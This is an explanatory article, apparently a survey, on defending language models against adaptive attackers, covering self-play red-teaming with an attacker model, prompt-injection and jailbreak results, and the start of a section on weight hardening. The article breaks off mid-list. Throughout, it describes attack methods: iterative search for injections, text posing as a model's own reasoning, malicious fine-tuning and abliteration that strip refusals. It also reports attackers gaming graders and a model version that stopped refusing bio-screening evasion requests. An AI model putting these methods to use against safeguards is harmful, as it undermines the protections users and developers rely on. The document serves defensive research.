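# Defending AI models against attackers that learn: co-adaptive training, weight hardening and measures of resilience

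## What a learning attacker is and what each side can change

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests and to ignore instructions that strangers plant in web pages or emails. Some attackers try a trick they found online and give up when it fails, while others study the failure, change their method and try again. Those who adapt are harder to defend against, because a defence that stops every known trick may still fail against a new one. Researchers study this contest in adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer security that first focused on spam filters and image classifiers and later expanded to language models.

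An AI lab can run a model on its own servers, where customers send in text and get text back, or publish it as a file for anyone to download. OpenAI does both. It serves most of its models through ChatGPT and an API (a programming interface), and in August 2025 it published the gpt-oss models. Attackers can change only what goes into a hosted model, but they can change a published model itself.

### The basic terms

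A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it continues a text. Training sets their values. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and change.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might do this to make a model better at writing contracts, and an attacker might do it to remove safeguards. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually in the form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each large table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 numbers to train. This makes fine-tuning cheap for everyone, including attackers.

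A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines a harmful request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around refusals, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or role-play. *Prompt injection* is text planted in what a model reads, meant to make it follow the attacker instead of its user or developer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection direct when it is in the user's own message and tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it is in third-party material, such as a search result or the output of a software tool. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

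Attacks on published weights are called tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines this as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). One kind of tampering, *malicious fine-tuning*, is further training that removes a model's safeguards or teaches it a harmful ability. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to make a model give harmful responses. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* used the term for a more ambitious attack, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Another kind of tampering, abliteration, requires no training. The attacker estimates which internal signal carries refusal and removes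 it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of models altered in this way are already available online.

Defenders can counter tampering with *weight hardening*, which means changing the parameters before release so that later tampering works less well or takes more resources. The term does not cover guarding the file against theft. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights or internal activations.

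### How attackers learn

A *static attack*, such as a list of prompts that worked on last year's models, is fixed in advance and does not respond to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defence it faces. A *learning adversary* uses feedback from a defence to improve the next attempt, by hand, by search or by training a model.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most successful prompt attacks share one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how the defended model responds, keeps the promising ones and adjusts how it generates more. The adjustment can come from gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. It can also come from reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model by rewarding it for success, or from a search that mutates texts and selects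 among them. People can run the loop too, and Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 for an online competition.

Two simple defences against prompt injection show the difference a learning attacker makes. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues found that the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. Their own search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence.

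The *attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, so any reported percentage needs a stated denominator. The gap between the two measures grows as the attacker makes more attempts per test case. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

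The word "adaptive" also covers two abilities that Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. An adapted attack uses evasion methods that a person designed with the defence in mind. A self-adaptive attack also adjusts those methods by itself while it interacts with the target. They compare designing the methods to inventing a knob and adjusting them to turning it, and thought that nobody could yet automate the inventing. That view is now out of date, because OpenAI has since trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, to discover new kinds of prompt injection without a person's help.

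Defenders can learn too. A *co-adaptive defence* is one that its developer retrains or updates as the attacker improves. In *self-play*, the method behind GPT-Red, an attacker model and a defender model learn by playing against each other. In both cases the developer needs *held-out attacks*, which are attacks, attackers or scenarios kept out of the defender's training and used only for testing. Without them, a model may score well only because it has memorized the attacks it saw in training.

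### The contest as a min-max problem

Researchers usually write the contest as an optimization problem with two players:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, which the defender chooses. *a* is a single attack, and *A* is the set of attacks the defender wants to withstand, such as all prompts of up to 2,000 words or all fine-tuning runs of up to 500 steps. *L* is the loss, a number that grows with the damage, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers under attack. If the attack changes an input, *L* is measured by running the original model on the altered input. If the attack tampers with the model, it turns θ into new weights, and *L* is measured on those.

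The formula reads from the inside out. For any given θ, the attacker finds the attack in *A* that maximizes the loss. The defender anticipates this and picks the θ that makes this maximum loss as small as possible. An exact solution guarantees that no attack in *A* can cause a loss greater than the final value of *L*, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside *A*.

The better choice of defence depends on which attacks *A* includes, as an example with invented numbers shows. With defence X, a model answers 10% of harmful requests after 100 steps of malicious fine-tuning and 90% after 1,000 steps. With defence Y, it answers 30% and 60%. If *A* contains only runs of up to 100 steps, the defender should choose X, because its worst case is 10% and Y's is 30%. If *A* extends to 1,000 steps, the defender should choose Y, because its worst case is 60% and X's is 90%.

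Defences differ in which attacks they assume. Most methods that developers can apply before release assume an attacker who uses low-rank or other parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that they fall short when the attacker fine-tunes all the weights. Muhamed and colleagues instead defend against attacks that edit weights and activations without any training, such as abliteration. They exclude gradient-based fine-tuning because free abliteration tools are the easy route for most people. But a good result against abliteration is no evidence about fine-tuning, or vice versa.

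As it stands, a useless model can also satisfy the formula. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a lab could overwrite the weights with random noise, and no amount of modest tampering would then get anything harmful out of them. The problem therefore needs a second condition on *utility*, meaning how well the model still does its legitimate work. The defender can either choose only among parameters whose score on ordinary tasks is at least some value *u*, or add a penalty for lost ability to the loss. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two hardening methods, TAR and SEAM, as using the second approach, with a total loss equal to the loss of the safeguard plus λ times a loss for forgetting useful things. λ sets how much protection the developer will give up to keep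 the model useful.

### Where the formula came from

Training a model against attacks that are updated as it learns is older than today's chatbots. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled image classifiers with a method that took little computation. They shifted every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raised the classifier's loss. One network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers then trained on a mixture of clean and altered digits, continually recomputing the alterations to target the current version of the network. The error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise hardly helped, leaving the error at 86% or more, so the benefit came from aiming the alterations at the network.

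Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this practice into the min-max form, borrowing from a long tradition in statistics:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In this version, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *D* is the source of such pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the picture and must choose δ from *S*, which corresponds to *A*. Mądry and colleagues let *S* contain every perturbation that changes no pixel's value by more than a set amount. Rotating the picture or pasting a sticker on it usually produces a perturbation outside *S*, which the guarantee does not cover.

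To find the worst δ to train against, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that increases the loss and returns to *S* whenever a step leads outside. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Training against these attacks still gave only partial protection. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, the trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

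Defenders of language models use the same formula, but they lack a fairly dependable way to solve its inner half, which is finding the worst attack. Text is made of discrete words, and a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on prompts were still unreliable and that skilled people often did better than automated methods. In practice, developers therefore train against the worst attack that the available tools can find, which may not be the worst one possible.

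In tampering, the attacker adds δ to the weights instead of the input, so θ + δ replaces *x* + δ in the formula. The maximum also moves outside the average, because the attacker has to choose one altered set of weights for every prompt, whereas an attacker on inputs can choose a new perturbation for each picture. Developers approximate this maximum too. TAR, the training method of Tamirisa and colleagues mentioned above, replaces it with the average loss over a sample of simulated attacks.

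### Who moves last

An attack surface is the part of a system that an attacker can reach. The hosted model in the running example exposes its inputs, which are the user's messages and any web pages, files and tool outputs the model reads. The published model also exposes its weights.

A lab that hosts its model can respond to attackers by retraining the model, putting filters in front of it, watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, or withdrawing the model. It can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after its April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). If the lab lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, the training still happens on the lab's own machines, where it can inspect the data.

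A model's weights do not change while someone is probing it, so the lab needs other ways to respond between updates. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call these active defences and argue that robust training cannot replace them. They study image classification, where a system called Blacklight checks for queries that are too similar to earlier ones. Any visible response gives a learning attacker information, and a later attack, OARS, beat Blacklight by using each rejection as a hint about what to change.

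Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can't change the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, another company that publishes its models, also calls release irreversible. Whoever runs the model can switch off any filters that ship with the weights, and no central operator sees how people use it. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models, at over 3 million a month. The lab can publish a better-protected successor, but the old copies will still work.

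In the formula, the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses after seeing θ. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The lab plays it repeatedly for the hosted model, choosing a new θ after each attack it discovers, but only once for the published model, against everyone who ever downloads the file, including people using methods that don't exist yet.

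In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of the attacker's advantage of moving last. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and ran the same harmful fine-tuning on each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. The attacker used no special technique and just kept training for three full passes over the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defender cannot win by training longer in advance, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack afterwards. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on one of the four models, and in several runs the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general ability.

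Casper and colleagues go further and argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, hardening can only increase the amount of fine-tuning or data that tampering requires. Much of the work on open weights therefore measures *recovery time*, the number of training steps or tokens an attacker needs to restore a suppressed ability.

### Writing down the threat model

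A threat model describes the attacker that a defence is meant to resist. A claim of robustness can be checked if the threat model specifies five things: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and *attack budget* (queries, training steps, data, compute, money or working hours), and the utility that the defended or tampered model must keep. The first four together determine *A*, and the fifth sets the floor *u*.

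The table gives the entries for the lab's two models. The hosted column largely follows the rules under which Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red. The other column combines the assumptions of several tampering studies. The number of queries is only an example.

| Entry | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model leak a user's private data or run a destructive command | Obtain a copy that answers harmful requests |
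| Knowledge | How the defence works, the user's latest message and the original text of the page or file under attack; no weights | How the defence works, and every weight; no copy from before the hardening |
| Access | Alter one tool output or a few ordinary files; send queries and read the replies | Read and change all weights and activations; run the model with any code |
| Budget | 1,000 queries | 500 steps of fine-tuning |
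| Utility | The defended model still completes its users' tasks | The released model stays useful; the tampered copy loses at most 10% of its score on a test of general ability |

Both columns assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Muhamed and colleagues adopt it but assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the hardening. That assumption is reasonable for a new release, but if the lab had already published an unprotected version, the attacker would use that instead.

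Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who see all the weights and can compute gradients, from two kinds of black-box attacker, who can only send queries. One kind also receives the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word, while the other sees only the finished reply. Anyone who downloads a model has white-box access. A lab can limit what its hosted model shows, but GPT-Red often received probabilities during training, which gave it more information than an attacker who sees only replies.

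Without the utility entry, either side could misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Hossain and colleagues, whose benchmark TamperBench compares attacks on open models, count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they drop this condition, some tampered models look very harmful by the usual measure but may be too damaged to give anyone practical help.

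Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues set limits such as 500 steps and exclude anyone who could use a large part of the model's original training budget, since that person could train a model without safeguards. Nasr and colleagues, who study attacks through prompts, set no tight limit because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They do not count a defence as a real barrier if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

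The stricter view is easier to hold for a hosted model, which the lab can patch later, than for published weights, where it would rule out almost every current defense. The debate over published weights is therefore about how large an attack budget is realistic. Five hundred steps of fine-tuning is a low bar, since Casper and colleagues note that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data may be harder to get, but it is unclear how much that slows an attacker down.

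## Training the attacker and the defender against each other

A lab that wants its hosted model to withstand a well-equipped attacker needs strong attacks to train on, and these are scarce. Developers usually collect attacks from human testers, language models told to write them, and abuse of live products, then reward the model for resisting those attacks. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red at OpenAI, argue that such collections are so small that a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

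Self-play replaces the collection of attacks with a second model that keeps producing new ones. The attacker is rewarded when an attack works and the defender when it resists. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones, which gives the defender harder attacks to train on. In the min-max formula, the attacker model stands in for the inner maximum, the search for the worst attack. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, was the largest published example at the time. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

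### One round of self-play

Suppose the defender is an assistant whose user wants slides based on some downloaded market reports. A round of GPT-Red's training then goes like this:

1. The training program draws a scenario: a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a pool of models.
2. It chooses where the attack may go, here one of the market reports, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking the user's (simulated) private data. The attacker usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text of the report.
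3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises the draft. It repeats this until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing a file the attacker has no right to touch. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the final attack into the report and lets the defender carry on with the slides.
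6. It scores both sides. The attacker's score depends on whether it reached its goal, and the defender's on whether it completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models' weights, making the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely.

The repeated queries in step 3 make the attacker considerably stronger. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker without special training a fixed number of queries to use either in independent attempts or in sequence, learning from each reply. The sequential attacker broke more test cases with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased.

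Step 4 includes checks because a model rewarded for success will take any shortcut that counts as success. In the jailbreak scenarios, for example, an attacker could paste in harmful text and ask for a translation. The reply would be harmful but would tell the user nothing new, so the checks reject such attacks. Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. In the direct-injection scenarios, attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which the automatic grader marks a sensible reply as a failure, so the defender loses points for something a person might not call a mistake.

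OpenAI makes most of the attack scenarios by converting tasks it already uses to train its models in ordinary skills, such as web browsing, email, coding and operating a computer from screenshots. When it trains its models to do a new kind of work, it can convert those tasks too.

### Why the defender also has to finish its task

If resisting attacks were the only way to earn a reward, the defender might learn to ignore files or abandon any task that looked odd, because a model that never opens an email cannot fall for an injection in one. Wallace and colleagues therefore want the defender to ignore the malicious instructions and still solve the original problem. This requirement builds the utility condition from the min-max problem into the reward.

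As a result, the attacker's and defender's rewards are often not opposites. If the assistant ignores the injection but does a bad job on the slides, both the attacker and the defender have failed. Direct injections are simpler because the defender's whole task is to obey the developer's instruction, such as never revealing a PIN. In that case, one side usually succeeds when the other fails, and a short program can check which side won.

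Other self-play systems keep the defender useful by mixing harmless requests into training. Without these requests, the defender could learn to refuse every prompt. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a system that trains the attacker and the defender in alternating phases and rewards the defender on harmless tasks as well as for resisting attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which the attacker sometimes rewrites a harmless request to look suspicious and scores if the defender refuses it.

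### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

A trained attacker tends to settle on one kind of attack, which researchers call mode collapse. A successful attack earns the same reward whether the method is new or old, so once the attacker finds a reliable method, training does little to push it towards others. This is bad for the defence, because a defender trained against only one type of attack learns to stop only that type. Automated attackers before GPT-Red had a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says they often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work.

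Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker helps. In a small-scale version of the game, limited to direct injections, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model prompted to attack, a fixed model that could also query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model trained alongside the defender. Defenders that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests by the end of training.

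During these runs, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly. The attacker found an approach that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Crude attempts to override the instructions came early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that poses as the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

Waves like these can also mean that neither side is improving. As in rock-paper-scissors, an attacker could rotate among a few tricks, dropping each one when the defender learns to resist it and returning to it once that resistance fades. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and ran attacker checkpoints against both earlier and later defender checkpoints. An attacker that had adapted only to its current opponent would do poorly against old defenders whose weaknesses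 it no longer exploited. But later attackers did better against every defender checkpoint, with few exceptions.

They also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. They do not publish the data for this comparison. Liu and colleagues measured a similar narrowing in much smaller models. Their attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse in meaning.

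In OpenAI's early experiments with GPT-Red, the attacker often collapsed when it trained against a single defender, even though that defender was also learning. OpenAI switched to a population of defenders, including models that are highly robust to different types of attack. An attacker facing this group can't rely on one method and has to look for each defender's own weakness.

To see whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took the attacks it had found against one defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But the experiment does not measure how much diversity the population added, because it did not include a comparable attacker trained against a single defender. The case for populations therefore depends partly on the developers'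 account of their early runs.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Self-play also has a theoretical attraction, which Liu and colleagues set out for Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it receives a request and rewrites it. As the defender, it replies to the result. In each role it can reason privately before it answers, and separate models judge whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The idealized game is

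$$\min_{\alpha}\ \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(p, q)\,]$$

Here α is the attacker's strategy, which gives the probability of sending each possible prompt *p*, and β is the defender's strategy for choosing a reply *q* to that prompt. 𝔼 is the average over the prompts and replies that the two strategies produce. The reward *r* runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the reply is unsafe. The defender tries to raise *r* and the attacker tries to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum.

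A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, always scores exactly zero.

Under that assumption, none of the defender's replies can score below zero at equilibrium. The defender can always refuse everything, which would give it an average of zero, so its average at equilibrium must be at least zero, or it would switch to refusing. If its reply to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero. That would be an improvement for the attacker, and at equilibrium no improvement is possible.

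This guarantee is stronger than any test can give, because it covers prompts that nobody has thought of. But it holds only if neither player could do better with any other strategy. Real training does not meet that condition, because it makes small adjustments and finds only improvements close to the current strategy. An attacker that has collapsed onto a few types of attack can stop improving long before it runs out of successful prompts, and the game would then appear to have reached an equilibrium when it had not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

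"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee does not rule out harmful replies that the reward model mistakenly scores as safe. If the defender picks its replies partly at random, as language models usually do, the argument bounds only the average score for each prompt, and several good replies could offset an occasional harmful one.

Liu and colleagues train a different game from the one in the theorem. The defender gains points for refusing harmful requests and loses points for refusing harmless ones, so a refusal no longer scores zero. Both roles earn a bonus for correct formatting, and the attacker earns another for keeping the request's original intent. The other side loses nothing when a player earns these bonuses, so the game is not zero-sum. GPT-Red's rewards for indirect injections are not zero-sum either, and the theorem does not cover them.

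*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum requirement and gives the attacker and the defender separate weights. Sharing weights, as Self-RedTeam does, saves memory and computation, but the resulting model is trained to write attacks as well as resist them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that its customers do not get access to a skilled attacker.

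Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On 14 safety benchmarks, self-play produced substantially more robust models than training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Their headline result, a reduction of up to 95% in attack success, is relative to models with ordinary safety training and no self-play, so it does not measure how much self-play adds to defender-only training. They also found that training on the game's rewards alone could make the model worse at open-ended conversation, and added ordinary examples of good answers to limit the damage.

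### What OpenAI's models gained

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it on a range of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. According to its announcement, the company used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 only after this run was complete. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from the attacks of a finished attacker, a looser arrangement than in the experiments above, where the two sides adapted to each other throughout. In OpenAI's products, most of the adaptation happens from one model generation to the next. OpenAI has trained every production model since at least GPT-5.3 on attacks from a predecessor of GPT-Red.

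OpenAI tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, run by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. It had not trained on these scenarios or goals. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its assigned goals against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. One goal was to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

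Some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from search, which needs no special training. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender and revise. GPT-Red's training added a further gain. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

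The same attacker had far less success against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It had a sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Resistance to attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning changed the most, rising from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

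To test resistance to indirect injections, OpenAI ran GPT-Red against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios, letting it query the model and revise its attacks. Its success rate fell with every new model, to below 4% of attempts for GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested the models without the filters and other protections they have in a product, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the figure is per attempt, and a persistent attacker can make many attempts.

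To check that GPT-5.6 had not just memorized attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against a defender model. They trained GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. A random split would have made the two halves equally difficult. Splitting by strength is closer to what happens after release, when a model faces stronger attacks than those it trained on. The drawback is that GPT-5.6 never learned from the best of these attacks.

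OpenAI also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these held-out sets. These rates are lower than the other results, but OpenAI chose many of the attacks because they had worked before, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a typical attack would succeed. GPT-5.6 carried much of its resistance over to harder and unfamiliar cases, though nearly half the attacks in the worst set still succeeded. However, the same attacker produced both halves of the strength split, so the attacks in each half may follow similar patterns.

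OpenAI reports that making GPT-5.6 more robust did not affect its ordinary abilities. It also ran separate tests for unnecessary refusals.

### Results for later models

OpenAI kept the method for its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives results from OpenAI's own automated attacks and from a Gray Swan benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figures that OpenAI reported in October for GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same generation. The table shows failures, so lower is better.

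| Model | Direct injections, OpenAI's tests | Indirect injections, OpenAI's tests | Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | no figure |

By OpenAI's own measure, direct injection is close to solved but indirect injection is not. GPT-6 Sol failed on indirect attacks almost 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, so a lab cannot assume that every model in a generation is as robust as the best one.

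Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, failures fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own indirect tests but only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%, on Gray Swan's outside benchmark. Gray Swan's figure covers 15 attempts, so the units differ. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only about a 3.5-fold drop. Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,810 attacks in its 2026 competitions. GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, apart from one that the grader misjudged, so the new human attacks of the next few months were considerably more effective against it.

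For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that had no part in its training. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from such an attacker. In another test, the attackers adapted over several turns of conversation, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test. These results are better evidence of general robustness than another test against GPT-Red would be, although OpenAI built these attackers too.

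The trend did not continue smoothly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and had adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. For example, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested an early version with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests about evading biological screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and every version with full production safeguards refused throughout.

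These regressions involve harmful requests from users and are weak evidence about prompt injection, which GPT-Red's developers trained against more. They do show that a new model can be less robust than its predecessor, so labs have to train and test each new model for robustness.

### Whether the cycle improves itself

OpenAI describes its method as a flywheel in which each more robust model gives the next attacker a better opponent to learn from, and the stronger attacker then makes the next model more robust. The checkpoint experiment supports this within a single training run. There is much less evidence that the cycle works across generations or against outside attackers.

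Most of the figures above come from GPT-Red or its relatives. A model that trains against GPT-Red may partly be learning patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks, in which case a test by GPT-Red would exaggerate the model's robustness. OpenAI has good reason to keep such an attacker private, but this prevents outsiders from repeating its tests, and they have little to use instead. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found only one adaptive attacker with public code. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older Google model.

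Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how well defenders resist attacks as both sides get stronger. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the defending model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario and shared what they learned. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender held out for 150 queries. Both rows and columns run from the weakest model to the strongest.

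| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The bottom row shows that a near-perfect score against weak attackers may not hold against stronger ones. Gemini 4 Argon held out in every scenario against the three weaker attackers, but a team of copies of itself broke through in 13% of them, and in 34% when the attackers could use their full budget of 320 queries. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against GPT-6 Astra could likewise reflect an attacker that has fallen behind the model it attacks. Kurakin and colleagues did not test any OpenAI models, so it is unknown how much, if at all, a stronger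 attacker would raise that rate.

The results are more encouraging on the diagonal, where each model faces copies of itself. Resistance there went from 17% to 82%, 73% and 87%, so newer defenders were mostly better at resisting attackers of their own generation. This is roughly what a working flywheel should produce. But Kurakin and colleagues do not say how Google trained these defenders, and four models from one company are a small sample.

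The attackers in that study were general-purpose models with good instructions, a way to share notes and a library of strategies from earlier runs. None had gone through anything like GPT-Red's training. Attackers outside the labs can therefore improve whenever they get access to a more capable model, without running any self-play. The training cycle has to make the defender more robust faster than these attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues doubt that training the model can be enough and recommend several layers of defence.

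Self-play also searches only the scenarios that its developers build. An attack spread over several tool results, for example, is outside GPT-Red's threat model, so training would not reward GPT-Red for finding it. Wallace and colleagues say the 84% result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because humans may come up with scenarios or classes of attack that it never considers.

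Wallace and colleagues also note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some test scores from reaching 100%. They call robustness "far from solved", and OpenAI continues to use human and outside red-teamers, layered safeguards and live monitoring alongside GPT-Red. When one of these red-teamers finds a new class of attack, the developers have to turn it into training scenarios before it can be used in self-play, and in the meantime the lab has to patch the deployed model.

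## Training weights to withstand malicious fine-tuning

A model's resistance to malicious fine-tuning is fixed when its weights are published, and ordinary safety training provides little of it. Such training finds weights at which the model refuses harmful requests, but it does not account for the model's behavior at nearby weights, which an attacker can reach with a short run of fine-tuning.

Weight hardening brings those nearby weights into the training. Most methods repeat some version of this cycle:

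1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
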